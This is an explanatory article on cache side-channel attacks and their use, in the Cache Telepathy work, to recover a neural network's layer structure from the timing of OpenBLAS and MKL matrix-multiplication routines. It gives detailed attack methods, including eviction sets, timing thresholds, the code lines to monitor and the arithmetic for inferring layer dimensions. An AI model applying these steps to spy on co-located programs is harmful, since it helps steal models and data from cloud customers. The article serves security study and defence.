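# Cache side channels that reveal neural network structure, and the cache designs meant to stop them

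## How can one program see what another does in a shared cache?

A side channel leaks a secret through the side effects of a computation, such as its running time, power use or sound. Cache side channels depend on a processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data and program code. Programs that run at the same time on one processor usually share part of this memory. When one program loads something into the shared part, it may displace another program's data or code, and that program then runs very slightly slower. A program that carefully times its own memory accesses can detect these delays and work out what the other program has been doing.

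The early attacks targeted encryption keys. In *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes to it and 65 milliseconds of measurement. If the program sharing the cache runs a neural network, the cache can leak the network's structure, meaning the number, type, dimensions and connections of its layers. The structure is separate from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

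It may seem odd to go to such trouble for the shape of a network when the weights hold what it has learned. Owners do often keep the structure confidential, because it largely determines how accurate and how fast the network is. The better reason, which Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas set out in *Cache Telepathy*, is that other attacks start from it. The published method for copying a model's weights has the attacker send made-up inputs to the model, record the answers, and train a substitute on them, and it assumes that the substitute has the same structure as the original. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, also involves training imitations with the victim's structure, to learn how such a network responds to inputs it has and has not met before. An attacker who lacks the structure has to train a substitute for each candidate in turn, at hours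 to days apiece, and the candidates are far too many for that. (All this matters less if the owner simply took a well-known published design, since an attacker might guess it.)

The attacker in this literature is an ordinary program without administrator rights. It runs on one core (an independent processing unit) of a chip while the victim runs on another. It cannot read the victim's memory, and the attack does not depend on breaking that protection. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues) does not assume a flaw in the software that separates a data centre's customers, or that the attacker shares memory or a core with the victim. It does assume that the attacker knows which software the victim is running. Yan and colleagues think this is realistic for neural networks, since the popular frameworks and most of the mathematical libraries beneath them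 are public. Their attacker starts out knowing nothing about the network itself and can only send it queries, like any other customer. The attacker also has to get onto the victim's chip, which these papers take as given. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacks can work on commercial cloud machines.

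### Lines, sets and ways

Processors have caches because main memory is slow. *Cache-Based Side Channels* (Yan, 2019) gives typical response times in clock cycles, the processor's basic ticks, which each last a fraction of a nanosecond. The first-level cache holds 32 to 64 kilobytes and responds within a few cycles. The second-level cache holds 256 kilobytes to a megabyte and takes 10 to 20 cycles. Both are usually private, meaning that only one core can use them. All the cores share the last-level cache, which holds several megabytes to tens of megabytes and takes 40 to 60 cycles. Main memory takes 200 to 300 cycles. The processor checks these in order and stops at the first one that holds the data it needs.

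A cache stores memory in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes each. These lines hold program code as well as data, so the lines a program accesses can reveal which function it is executing and which data it is reading.

A given line cannot go just anywhere in the cache. The hardware divides the cache into sets, and the line's address determines its set. Within the set there are a few interchangeable places, the ways, and the line may occupy any of them. In the notation of Tromer and colleagues, a cache with S sets and lines of B bytes puts the byte at address a into set number

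⌊a / B⌋ mod S,

that is, divide the address by the line size, drop the fraction, and keep the remainder after dividing by the number of sets. With 64-byte lines and 2,048 sets, address 8,000 belongs to set 125. So does address 139,072, exactly 128 kibibytes further on, and so does every address at a further multiple of that distance. A great many lines in memory therefore compete for the handful of ways in each set, and some of those lines belong to the victim while others belong to the attacker.

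When a new line arrives at a full set, the cache has to evict a line already there. The replacement policy determines which one. Most processors approximate "least recently used", which evicts the line that has gone longest without an access.

The attacks work because a program can time a request to tell whether its line was in the cache (a hit) or not (a miss). On the machine that Yan simulated, a hit in the shared cache takes 48 cycles on average and a miss takes 170, so an attacker can set a threshold at 100 and seldom be wrong. Real hardware shows a comparable gap. Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, timed 100,000 loads from the first-level cache and 100,000 from main memory on a desktop Intel processor. Nearly all the first-level loads took 44 cycles, including the timing overhead. Over 98% of the loads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took less than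 200. According to Intel's documentation, a load from the shared third-level cache takes 22 to 39 cycles longer than one from the first-level cache. Yarom and Falkner settled on a threshold of 120.

Tromer and colleagues note that the operating system's virtual memory protects the data in the cache but leaves the pattern of accesses partly exposed.

### How an eviction reaches another core's private cache

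The attacker and victim run on different cores, so the only cache they share is the last-level cache, where many of the victim's memory accesses are hidden. A core accesses the shared cache only when its private caches lack the line. Suppose the victim calls the same function a thousand times. The first call brings the function's code into the private cache, and the other 999 use that copy without reaching the shared cache, so they change nothing that the attacker could time. Liu and colleagues list this first among the difficulties of attacking the last-level cache.

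The way around it is a design choice that Intel made for reasons unrelated to security. An inclusive cache is a shared cache that holds a copy of every line in the private caches. The arrangement simplifies bookkeeping, because the hardware can find out which cores hold a line by looking in a single place. It also comes with an obligation. If the shared cache evicts a line, the hardware has to delete the private copies too, or the shared cache would no longer hold everything that the private caches hold. A line that a core loses in this way is an inclusion victim. (The fixed term is unfortunate here, since "victim" otherwise means the attacked program.)

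So an attacker with no access to the victim's private caches can still remove a line from them by evicting the same line from the shared cache. The next time the victim accesses that line, the request misses in the private caches and goes to the shared cache, where the attacker can detect it.

Yan argues that every successful eviction attack on an inclusive cache relies on inclusion victims, which are lines removed from a private cache because the shared cache evicted them. One round of an attack lasts only several thousand cycles, because longer rounds make the measurement less precise. A line that the victim has used normally won't leave the victim's private cache by itself in that time, so the attacker has to force it out each round. Some newer processors have shared caches that are not inclusive, but they still keep a directory, an on-chip table of which cores hold which lines, and conflicts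 in the directory can also produce inclusion victims.

### Three attacks on a single set

The three main attacks all repeat the same three steps, which Yan calls interfere, wait and analyse. For example, consider a four-way set in an inclusive shared cache that always evicts the least recently used line. The victim has just used a line V, which occupies one way of the set and also has a copy in the victim's private cache. The other three ways are empty. The attacker has an eviction set, which is a group of its own lines, here A1 to A4, whose addresses all map to the same cache set as V.

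To interfere, the attacker reads A1, A2, A3 and A4 in turn. The first three fill the empty ways, so the cache evicts V, the oldest line, to make room for A4. This also removes V from the victim's private cache. The set now contains A1, A2, A3 and A4.

Then the attacker waits. If the victim doesn't use V during this time, the set stays as it is. If it does, the victim's core misses at every cache level and fetches the line from main memory, and the shared cache evicts A1 to make room. The set now contains V, A2, A3 and A4.

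The attacks differ in how they analyse the result. In **Prime+Probe**, the attacker times reads of its own four lines. With the latencies of Yan's simulated machine, and ignoring copies in the attacker's private cache, four hits take 4 × 48 = 192 cycles. If the victim has displaced A1, the attacker gets three hits and a miss, which take 314 cycles, provided it reads the newest line first. If it started with A1 instead, fetching A1 would evict A2, fetching A2 would evict A3, and so on until all four reads had missed, taking 680 cycles. In either order, a slow result means that the victim was active, and the probe refills the set with the attacker's lines, which prepares it for the next round.

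Prime+Probe needs an eviction set and a timer, but the attacker does not have to share memory with the victim. Its signal is less specific, because the attacker learns only that something displaced a line in this set. That could have been V or any other line that maps to the same set, including one that belongs to a third program.

**Evict+Reload** begins in the same way, with the attacker reading A1 to A4, but afterwards the attacker times a read of V itself. A fast read (48 cycles) means that the victim has brought V back into the cache, and a slow one (170 cycles) means that it hasn't. Besides an eviction set and a timer, the attack needs V to be in a page of memory that the attacker and victim share. Operating systems create such pages to save space. They keep one copy of a program library in memory for all the programs that use it, and some also merge pages with identical contents, a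 technique known as deduplication. The contents of these shared pages are public, but the attack reveals when the victim uses them, which is secret.

**Flush+Reload** uses Intel's clflush instruction instead of an eviction set. The instruction removes a given line from every cache on the chip, and ordinary programs can use it. The attacker flushes V, waits, and times a reload. The attack requires shared pages, clflush and a timer. Because the attacker monitors one particular line, other activity in the same set does not cause false alarms. However, the processor sometimes fetches a line on a guess, before the program requests it, and this can look like a real access.

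Removing the flush instruction would not help much. In *Cache Template Attacks*, Gruss, Spreitzer and Mangard (2015) compared how well the two reload attacks recognised presses of the letter n on a Linux desktop. Flush+Reload caught 98% of them with 2% false positives, and Evict+Reload caught 90% with 5%. Flushing a line took 41 cycles and evicting one took 325, because they used 48 accesses on a 12-way cache to be almost certain that the line had gone. Eviction is still quick enough for most purposes. Turning off shared memory helps more because it rules out both reload attacks. Yan and colleagues note that most cloud providers have disabled memory deduplication between customers for security reasons, and they therefore consider Prime+Probe the more practical attack. For rare events such as keystrokes, though, Gruss and colleagues judged Prime+Probe too sensitive to noise to be useful.

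Prime+Probe also takes more preparation. A line's physical address determines its set in the shared cache, but programs work with virtual addresses, which the operating system translates page by page. Translation leaves the position within a page unchanged. With the usual pages of 4 kibibytes, that position has too few bits to determine the set, but with large pages of 2 mebibytes it includes the whole set number. Intel's chips also divide the shared cache into slices and spread lines among them by an undocumented formula. To work without the formula, Liu and colleagues gathered lines with the same set number and used timing to find which ones pushed one another out of the cache. This took about 0.2 seconds for each set number. Since the attacker doesn't know where the victim's code is in memory, they then scanned the cache one set at a time for activity with the rhythm they expected of the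 victim's program.

### Active and passive attacks

Yan classifies all three as active attacks because the attacker changes the state of the cache before the victim acts. In a passive attack, the attacker only observes. In a cache-collision attack, for example, the attacker measures how long the victim's whole computation takes. This time varies with how often two of the victim's accesses fall in the same cache line, because the second access is then a hit. From enough timings, the attacker can infer something about the addresses the victim accessed.

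Yan considers active attacks effective against a wider range of programs. The thousand function calls above show why, since an access to a line already in the cache usually causes no detectable change. Defences have to deal with active and passive attacks separately, because a cache that prevents one program from evicting another's lines blocks the first step of an active attack but doesn't stop a passive attack, which doesn't use that step.

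### From single accesses to a timeline

In each round, the attacker learns only whether the victim used the line (or the set) during the wait. Repeating the round thousands of times gives the attacker a timeline of the victim's accesses. If the wait is too long, several accesses merge into one observation, but if it is too short, an access is more likely to coincide with the attacker's reload, and the attacker misses it.

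The standard demonstration attacks GnuPG 1.4.13, a free encryption program. To decrypt a message with RSA, GnuPG goes through the bits of a secret key one at a time. For every bit it squares an intermediate result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies. The attacker watches two cache lines, one in the code for squaring and one in the code for multiplying, and reads a squaring followed by a multiplication as a 1 and a squaring followed by another squaring as a 0. Using Flush+Reload between two virtual machines, Yarom and Falkner recovered an average of 96.7% of the key's bits from a single decryption or signature. A neural network spends most of its running time in matrix multiplication, where the number of repetitions depends on the dimensions of the layers rather than on a key.

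The 96.7% comes from a laboratory machine that was otherwise idle, and a busy server would be a harder target. Results across the field have similar limitations. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 83 papers on this broad family of attacks from 2014 to 2024 and found an average of 5.72 flaws per paper in experimental design or reporting, including missing error rates and tests on a single machine. They warn that very small changes to the target system can significantly change the results. An accuracy figure from one processor under one workload is good evidence that the leak exists there, but much weaker evidence of how well the attack would work on another machine.

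## How do a neural network's layers show up as cache accesses?

The attack on GnuPG recovers a key from the order in which two routines run. An attack on a neural network can begin similarly, by watching which functions a machine-learning framework calls. DeepRecon, the attack in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), extracts eight attributes of a network's structure this way, and its evaluation covers 13 networks. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepRecon can find the number and types of a network's layers but not their dimensions.

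Cache Telepathy targets GEMM (general matrix multiplication), the library routine that does most of the arithmetic. A layer's dimensions determine the sizes of the matrices that the library multiplies. Those sizes determine how many times the library's loops run, and each pass through a loop makes the processor fetch particular lines of the library's code. The attacker observes these fetches and uses them to infer the layer's dimensions. The weights don't affect the loop counts, so two networks with the same structure but different weights run the same loops the same number of times.

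### From layers to matrices

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each output (a "neuron") is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. The weights form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a 4,096 × 1,000 matrix. Running the layer means multiplying the inputs by this matrix. If the server handles several queries as a batch, it stacks their inputs as the rows of one matrix and still needs only one multiplication per layer. So in a network with only fully connected layers, the number of multiplications equals the number of layers, and the number of columns in each weight matrix equals the number of neurons in that layer.

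Many image-recognition networks are built mainly from convolutional layers. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of grids, called channels, which all have the same width and height. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. The layer's weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. A 3×3 filter covers a 3×3 patch of every input channel, so with 128 input channels it holds 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights. The layer places the filter over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products to get one output number. It then moves the filter along by one position and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole grid. The results for one filter make up one output channel, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 output channels.

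A common way to slide filters over a grid is to turn the operation into a matrix multiplication. The implementation writes each filter as a row of a filter matrix, and the patch of input beneath each filter position as a column of another matrix, the unrolled input. The product of the two contains the result of every filter at every position. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the unrolled input repeats many numbers. For example, a 3×3 filter has four positions on a single 4×4 grid, so the grid's 16 numbers become four columns of nine, or 36 numbers. This copying lets the framework hand the whole layer to a highly optimised library routine.

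Yan and colleagues work out the sizes of the matrices as follows.

| Layer | Matrix | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Input | Batch size | Inputs to the layer |
| Fully connected | Weights | Inputs to the layer | Neurons in the layer |
| Fully connected | Output | Batch size | Neurons in the layer |
| Convolutional | Filters | Number of filters | Input channels × filter width² |
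| Convolutional | Unrolled input | Input channels × filter width² | Output positions |
| Convolutional | Output | Number of filters | Output positions |

For example, a convolutional layer might have 128 input channels, each a 56×56 grid, and 256 filters of 3×3. Its filter matrix then has 256 rows and 1,152 columns. If the output grids are also 56×56, there are 3,136 output positions, so the unrolled input has 1,152 rows and 3,136 columns. Multiplying the two matrices takes about 925 million steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

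Without any adjustment the output grids would be slightly smaller than the input grids, because a 3×3 filter fits into only 54 positions across a width of 56. Designers often make up for this by padding the input with zeros around the edge. The output width is then

input width − filter width + padding + 1,

where the padding counts the added columns on both sides together. Here that is 56 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 56. (The formula that Yan and colleagues print leaves out the 1.)

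In convolutional layers, by contrast, the framework runs a separate multiplication for each input in the batch, so a batch of four produces four multiplications in a row with identical dimensions. The attacker can learn the batch size from the length of these runs, then divide the number of convolutional multiplications by it to get the number of convolutional layers. Networks that repeat the same layer several times in a row also produce runs of identical multiplications, but the attacker can usually tell the two apart because the batch size is the same throughout the network and the number of repeats usually varies.

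### How the library divides up a multiplication

GEMM multiplies a matrix A with m rows and k columns by a matrix B with k rows and n columns, and the attacker wants to find m, k and n. For a convolutional layer in Yan and colleagues' experiments, m is the number of output positions, k is the number of input channels times the filter width squared, and n is the number of filters. (In the table the filter matrix comes first. The library call amounts to the same product turned on its side, with the unrolled input as A and the filters as B, which exchanges the rows and columns of the result and leaves the numbers alone.)

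Their main experiments use OpenBLAS, a free library of linear algebra routines. OpenBLAS uses a method Goto and van de Geijn described in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* (2008), and its *Developer manual* for a recent release still refers programmers to that paper to understand the code.

The method exists because main memory is slow. A naive program that fetched two numbers for every multiplication and addition would do one arithmetic operation for each number it moved, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting. Goto and van de Geijn avoid this by cutting the matrices into blocks, a technique known as blocking or tiling. The program loads a block of A into the cache and uses it over and over before moving on to the next. If the block has P rows and Q columns, and B is wide, then every number moved between memory and cache supports about

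2PQ / (2P + Q)

operations. With P = 512 and Q = 256, the values on Yan and colleagues' machine, this comes to about 205.

A block cut from a larger matrix is scattered over many pages of memory, which causes a further delay. The processor keeps a small table of recent translations from virtual to physical addresses, and when a page is missing from the table, the processor stalls until it has looked the page up. Goto and van de Geijn point out that a program can hide a cache miss by requesting data early, but can't hide this kind of stall. They therefore copy each block into a compact buffer before using it, which they call packing. Packing takes little time compared with the arithmetic that follows. But it makes the library call a recognisable routine every time it starts on a new block, and the attacker counts these calls.

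OpenBLAS has three nested loops. The outer loop divides the n columns of B into groups of up to R, the middle loop divides the shared dimension k into pieces of up to Q, and the inner loop divides the m rows of A into pieces of up to P. Writing ⌈x⌉ for x rounded up to a whole number, the loops make

⌈n/R⌉, ⌈k/Q⌉ and ⌈m/P⌉

passes respectively. On Yan and colleagues' machine R is 16,384. Within each pass of the middle loop, three routines run in a fixed order:

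1. A routine called itcopy packs the first block of A.
2. A routine called oncopy packs 24 columns of B, and the kernel, which does the actual arithmetic, multiplies them by the packed block of A. Oncopy and the kernel alternate like this until they have dealt with all the columns in the group.
3. For each remaining block of A, itcopy packs the block and the kernel multiplies it by the columns of B that oncopy has already packed.

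The unroll width, 24, is another constant in the source code. When B has fewer than R columns, oncopy runs ⌈n/24⌉ times in each middle pass, and itcopy runs ⌈m/P⌉ times.

The blocks at the end of a loop are usually smaller because the dimensions rarely divide evenly. OpenBLAS splits what remains equally between the last two passes, so each gets (P + remainder)/2. For the 56×56 layer above, the blocks are as follows.

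| Dimension | Size | Largest block | Passes | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (output positions) | 3,136 | P = 512 | 7 | 5 of 512 and 2 of 288 |
| k (channels × filter width²) | 1,152 | Q = 256 | 5 | 3 of 256 and 2 of 192 |
| n (filters) | 256 | R = 16,384 | 1 | 1 of 256 |

Each of the five middle passes calls itcopy once, then oncopy 11 times (256/24 is 10.7, rounded up), then itcopy six more times. Every call after the first is accompanied by part of the arithmetic. The whole layer takes 35 calls to itcopy and 55 to oncopy.

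The attacker needs to know P, Q, R and the unroll width, which anybody can look up in OpenBLAS. The values vary with the processor and the type of number. Yan and colleagues' values are for double-precision numbers, which take up 8 bytes each. According to OpenBLAS's *FAQ*, the developers find the best values by experiment, and a common starting point is to let P × Q fill about half of the second-level cache. Yan and colleagues' values are well above that, since 512 × 256 numbers take up a mebibyte and the machine's second-level cache holds 256 kilobytes. The attack works whether or not the blocks fit, as long as the attacker has the right constants for the victim's machine. An attacker running on the same chip can easily find out which processor it is.

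### Why two lines of code are enough

In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Yan and colleagues explain that an attacker can't count passes by watching the instructions at the start of each loop. The code is so compact that the outer and middle loops begin in the same cache line, and the inner loop begins in a line very close by. A cache attack can't distinguish accesses within a line, so it would mix up the loops.

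The packing routines make better targets because they are some distance apart in memory. Their first instructions are a poor choice, though, because the processor sometimes fetches them when it wrongly predicts which way the program will branch. Each routine contains a loop that copies the numbers in the block. A line inside that loop is used many times per call, so the attacker sees a dense cluster of accesses rather than the isolated one that a wrong prediction would leave.

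In the experiments, the attacker checked one line in itcopy and one in oncopy every 2,000 clock cycles. The kernel runs after every packing call, so the attacker didn't need to watch it too. One published recording of a single middle pass shows one cluster for itcopy, then 11 for oncopy, then two more for itcopy. With the block sizes above, this would put n between 241 and 264 and m between 1,025 and 1,536. The 11 calls to oncopy and the arithmetic between them lasted about 5,000 checks, or about 450 per call, so the attacker could miss quite a few checks and still count the calls correctly.

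Prime+Probe recordings are much noisier than Flush+Reload recordings, partly because the cache doesn't always evict the line that the attacker expects. Yan and colleagues use the regularity of the loops to filter out noise, discarding clusters that are too short to be a packing call or whose distance from their neighbours doesn't match the spacing of the rest.

### Working backwards to the layer

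An attacker who records the 56×56 layer without knowing anything about it would see a pattern that repeats five times, with seven calls to itcopy and 11 to oncopy in each repeat.

The seven calls to itcopy mean that the library cut m into seven blocks. Since no block has more than 512 rows, m is somewhere between 3,073 and 3,584. To narrow this down, Yan and colleagues assume that the time for a block is proportional to its size. They compare the last inner pass with an ordinary one (leaving out the very first, which is slower because it includes the packing of B). Here the last pass should take 288/512, or 56%, of the ordinary time, which gives

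m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 5 × 512 + 2 × 288 = 3,136.

This step is the most exposed to measurement error. If the attacker measured the ratio as 50%, the answer would be 3,072. Yan and colleagues extracted the same value for a layer of ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition network, where the true number of positions is also 3,136. This 2% error does little harm if the attacker can assume that the grids are square. A 55×55 grid has 3,025 positions and would need six blocks rather than seven, while a 57×57 grid has 3,249, much further from the measured value than the 3,136 of a 56×56 grid.

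The number of repeats gives k, once the attacker knows that the outer loop ran only once. The calls to oncopy settle that. A full group of 16,384 columns would need 683 of them, so a count of 11 means that all the columns fit into one group. The five repeats are then the five passes of the middle loop, and the last of them should take three quarters as long as a full one, so

k = 3 × 256 + 2 × 192 = 1,152.

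If the outer loop ran several times, the attacker would have to distinguish its passes from those of the middle loop, which Yan and colleagues do by looking for repeats with fewer calls to oncopy. This is unlikely in convolutional layers because it would take more than 16,384 filters, and the researchers consider at most 2,048 per layer reasonable.

To estimate n, the attacker multiplies the 11 calls by the 24 columns that each one packs, which gives 264. The last call may have packed fewer than 24 columns, so n could be anything from 241 to 264. Yan and colleagues assume that designers choose multiples of 64, so they round to the nearest one and get 256 filters. If a designer had chosen 250, the rounding would give the wrong number, but the attacker's copy would be only slightly wrong.

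The filter width comes from dividing k by the number of input channels and taking the square root. The input channels of one layer are the output channels of the layer before, so the attacker already has this number from the previous recording. For the first layer, it is the number of channels in the network's input, which is public. In the example the width is

√(1,152 / 128) = √9 = 3.

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same step. In a layer with 64 input channels, a filter matrix of 64 rows and 576 columns implies a 3×3 filter, because 576/64 is also 9.

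The attack can succeed with imprecise measurements because the filter width has to be a whole number. An attacker who counted the five middle passes but timed nothing would know only that k is between 1,025 and 1,280, which puts k/128 between 8.01 and 10. The only square of a whole number in that range is 9, so the filter width must be 3 and k must be 1,152. The method assumes that filters are square, since a 2×4 filter has as many weights as a 1×8 one and would look the same, but Yan and colleagues note that nearly all modern networks use square filters.

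The attacker infers padding by comparing the number of output positions in the layer with the number in the layer before. A 3×3 filter on an unpadded 56×56 grid would produce 54 × 54 = 2,916 positions. The attacker finds 56 × 56 = 3,136, and concludes that the network added a border of zeros one position wide.

### What happens between the multiplications

Some parts of a network involve no matrix multiplication, so the attacker has to infer them from the dimensions of the surrounding layers or the time between those layers.

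Pooling layers shrink each channel, for instance by keeping only the largest number in every 2×2 square. The next convolutional layer then has a quarter as many positions as the attacker would otherwise expect. In ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues extracted m = 3,072 for one layer and could say only that m was between 524 and 1,536 for the next. The ratio of the two has to be the square of a whole number, and 3,072/4 = 768 is the only value in the range that qualifies, so the grid must have shrunk by a factor of two in each direction. (The true value is 784, a quarter of 3,136.)

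But a network can also shrink its grids by using a stride of two, where a convolutional layer moves its filters two positions at a time instead of one. This too cuts the number of positions to a quarter. The matrix sizes are the same in both cases, so an attacker using Cache Telepathy cannot tell them apart and has to keep both as candidates.

Shortcuts are connections that skip layers. In ResNet-50, the network adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one and passes on the sum. Between two matrix multiplications, the framework normally finishes processing one layer's output and prepares the next layer's input, and the length of this pause depends predictably on the sizes of the two matrices. The extra addition lengthens the pause, so a pause that is too long for those sizes suggests that a shortcut ends there. To find where it starts, the attacker looks for an earlier layer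 whose output has the same dimensions, because the network can only add outputs whose dimensions match.

The value of k can also rule out connections between layers. If layer X feeds layer Y directly, Y's k must equal the number of filters in X times the square of a whole number. A layer with k = 64, for example, cannot take its input directly from a layer with 256 filters.

Yan and colleagues show how these clues combine in the first module of ResNet-50, which has four convolutional layers, L1 to L4 in the order they run. The pause after L4 was much longer than its matrices could explain, so the next layer had to receive a sum. L1 had the same output dimensions as L4, so it was the other input to the sum. The dimensions also ruled out a direct connection from L1 to L2. The only remaining arrangement, which matches the real module, is that L1 and L2 both receive the module's input, L2 feeds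 L3, L3 feeds L4, and the network adds the outputs of L1 and L4. The method failed in the third and fourth modules, where the matrices are small and the pauses between multiplications are too short for an extra addition to stand out.

Activation functions are the simple non-linear functions that a network applies to each number after a layer's weighted sums. They don't affect the size of any matrix, so an attacker can't identify them from the multiplications. However, the most common one, ReLU, only replaces negative numbers with zero. The sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent functions are harder to compute, and programs generally call the standard mathematical library for them, so an attacker who also watches that library can tell ReLU from the other two. Yan and colleagues add that nearly all convolutional layers use ReLU or something close to it, so an attacker who didn't watch the library could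 assume ReLU and usually be right.

### Where the method gives only a range

The timing step compares a small block with a full one, but small matrices have no full block. If m is 784, OpenBLAS divides it into two blocks of 392, so the attacker sees two passes of equal length and can't tell how long a pass over 512 rows would have taken. The same happens with k. The method therefore gives only a range when m is at most 2P (1,024 with the constants above) or k is at most 2Q (512).

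Many ordinary layers fall below these limits. An output grid of 32×32 or smaller has at most 1,024 positions. A layer with 1×1 filters needs more than 512 input channels to exceed the limit for k, and one with 3×3 filters needs at least 57. The attacker doesn't have a comparable problem with the number of filters, which can be counted in steps of 24. An attacker might conceivably use a full block from a larger layer of the same network as the missing reference, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

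When the attack can only narrow a matrix dimension to a range, the relations between neighbouring layers can often determine its value. In one layer of ResNet-50's second module, the attack could place k only between 68 and 384. The layer before had a measured n of 118. A 1×1 filter would make k 118, which is within the range, but a 2×2 filter would make it 472, which is too large. So if the two layers connect, the filter must be 1×1. Connecting the layer to a different predecessor would give a different k, and if the attacker can't rule out either connection, both remain possible. The attack therefore outputs a set of candidate structures, and the size of the set depends on how many of these ambiguities remain.

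Intel does not publish the source code of MKL, a widely used competitor of OpenBLAS, so Yan and colleagues analysed the compiled program. They found the same sequence of packing and arithmetic as in OpenBLAS. To find the block sizes, they multiplied matrices of gradually increasing size and noted when the number of passes went up by one. For small matrices, MKL skips the packing and uses a single loop over the largest of the three dimensions. The attacker can still count the passes to estimate that dimension, but the time per pass gives only the product of the other two, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

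Later work has extended the approach to networks designed by automatic search, which combine more kinds of operation than hand-made ones. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) uses it to let owners check whether somebody has copied their design. According to that paper, Cache Telepathy, unlike the newer method, requires knowing the victim's network family in advance. The criticism seems fair, because the reconstruction depends heavily on the assumptions about square filters and multiples of 64. Those assumptions hold for the standard image-recognition networks in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but an attacker facing a less conventional design would have more candidates to consider.

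## How much of a network's structure have attacks recovered?

Yan and colleagues tested Cache Telepathy on two image-recognition networks. VGG-16 is a single chain of 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 is deeper and has shortcut connections. Both ran in the deep-learning framework Keras, using the numerical library Theano, on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8-megabyte shared cache. The attacker was a second process running on a different core under the same operating system.

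This setting was fairly easy for the attacker because no virtual machine separated the two programs and the network ran on a single thread. Servers often split one multiplication among several threads, and the experiments don't show how well the loop counts would work then. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* later used the method on a different machine, a six-core Xeon E5 with a 15-megabyte shared cache, monitoring the same two OpenBLAS routines at the same interval of 2,000 cycles.

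### How many candidates remain

Cache Telepathy measured n, the number of filters, almost exactly in every layer tested. It also measured m and k accurately throughout VGG-16, in the first of ResNet-50's four modules and in most of the fourth. In most of the second and third modules, the matrices were too small for the timing step, so the attack gave only ranges for m and k.

Prime+Probe gave somewhat different values from Flush+Reload, mainly in the third and fourth modules. False signals in a Flush+Reload recording are isolated, so the attacker can delete them, but in a Prime+Probe recording they can continue for several checks in a row. Discarding clusters of the wrong length or spacing removed enough of this noise for the attack on OpenBLAS to work.

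The attacker then ruled out the combinations of dimensions that couldn't fit together and counted the structures that were left.

| Network | Library | Candidates before the attack | After Flush+Reload | After Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | OpenBLAS | over 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | MKL | over 5.4 × 10¹² | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenBLAS | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 | MKL | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

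With OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe produced lists of the same length, so the extra noise in Prime+Probe did not affect the count. With MKL, the noise made a large difference because MKL uses a single loop for small matrices. Yan and colleagues found that Prime+Probe gave them no useful information about this loop, probably because their filter depends on the regular pattern of packing calls and the loop makes none. Flush+Reload needs less filtering and could still count the loop's passes.

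Nearly all of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates come from ResNet-50's fourth module, where the matrices are small. Without that module, the count falls to 41,472. Intel presumably wrote the single loop for speed, so its value as a defence is accidental. It doesn't protect layers with large matrices.

The attacker has to train the candidates to find out which one to use. Yan and colleagues assume that training each network takes two days on one graphics processor (GPU), rented at about $3 an hour, or $144 per candidate. Training all the candidates would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 on OpenBLAS and about $74,000 for ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 on MKL, it would cost over $884,000 even with Flush+Reload. The attacker can rent many GPUs to train the candidates at the same time, and could spend less by stopping as soon as one of them imitates the victim well enough.

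### What the counts assume

The starting numbers in the table depend on what the researchers counted as a reasonable network. They allowed a convolutional layer to have any multiple of 64 filters up to 2,048, which gives 32 choices, and a square filter of any width from 1 to 11. That makes 32 × 11 = 352 options per layer. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer, which it repeats, and

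352⁵ ≈ 5.4 × 10¹².

So the count covers each kind of convolutional layer once and leaves out the three fully connected layers.

ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, and Yan and colleagues allow L × 2^(L−1) ways of connecting L layers. For a module of four layers this is 4 × 8 = 32. Sixteen layers in four such modules would give

352¹⁶ × 32⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁴⁶,

which is close to the published figure.

These starting numbers are too low in one respect, because they assume that the attacker already knows the number of layers and the type of each, and they leave out pooling and strides. But they also count filter sizes that designers don't commonly use. An attacker who began with the common sizes would have far fewer candidates to eliminate, so the reduction would look less dramatic. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) cites the preprint of Cache Telepathy for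 a reduction from 10³⁵ candidates to 16. Because the starting number depends on these assumptions, the length of the final list is more informative than the size of the reduction.

Each measurement of n is consistent with 24 values, and the final list is short partly because Yan and colleagues assume the correct one is the nearest multiple of 64. Without that assumption, the five layers of VGG-16 could have up to 24⁵, or about eight million, times as many candidates, though measurements from neighbouring layers might exclude some of them. Most of these candidates would be nearly identical networks, so the researchers call the attack successful if it produces a reasonable number of candidates whose dimensions are the same as the victim's or very similar.

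In their 2018 preprint, Yan and colleagues called Cache Telepathy a "fast and accurate mechanism to steal" a network's structure. In the 2020 version, they called it "an efficient mechanism to help obtain" the structure, a more modest description that fits the results better.

### Watching the framework's functions

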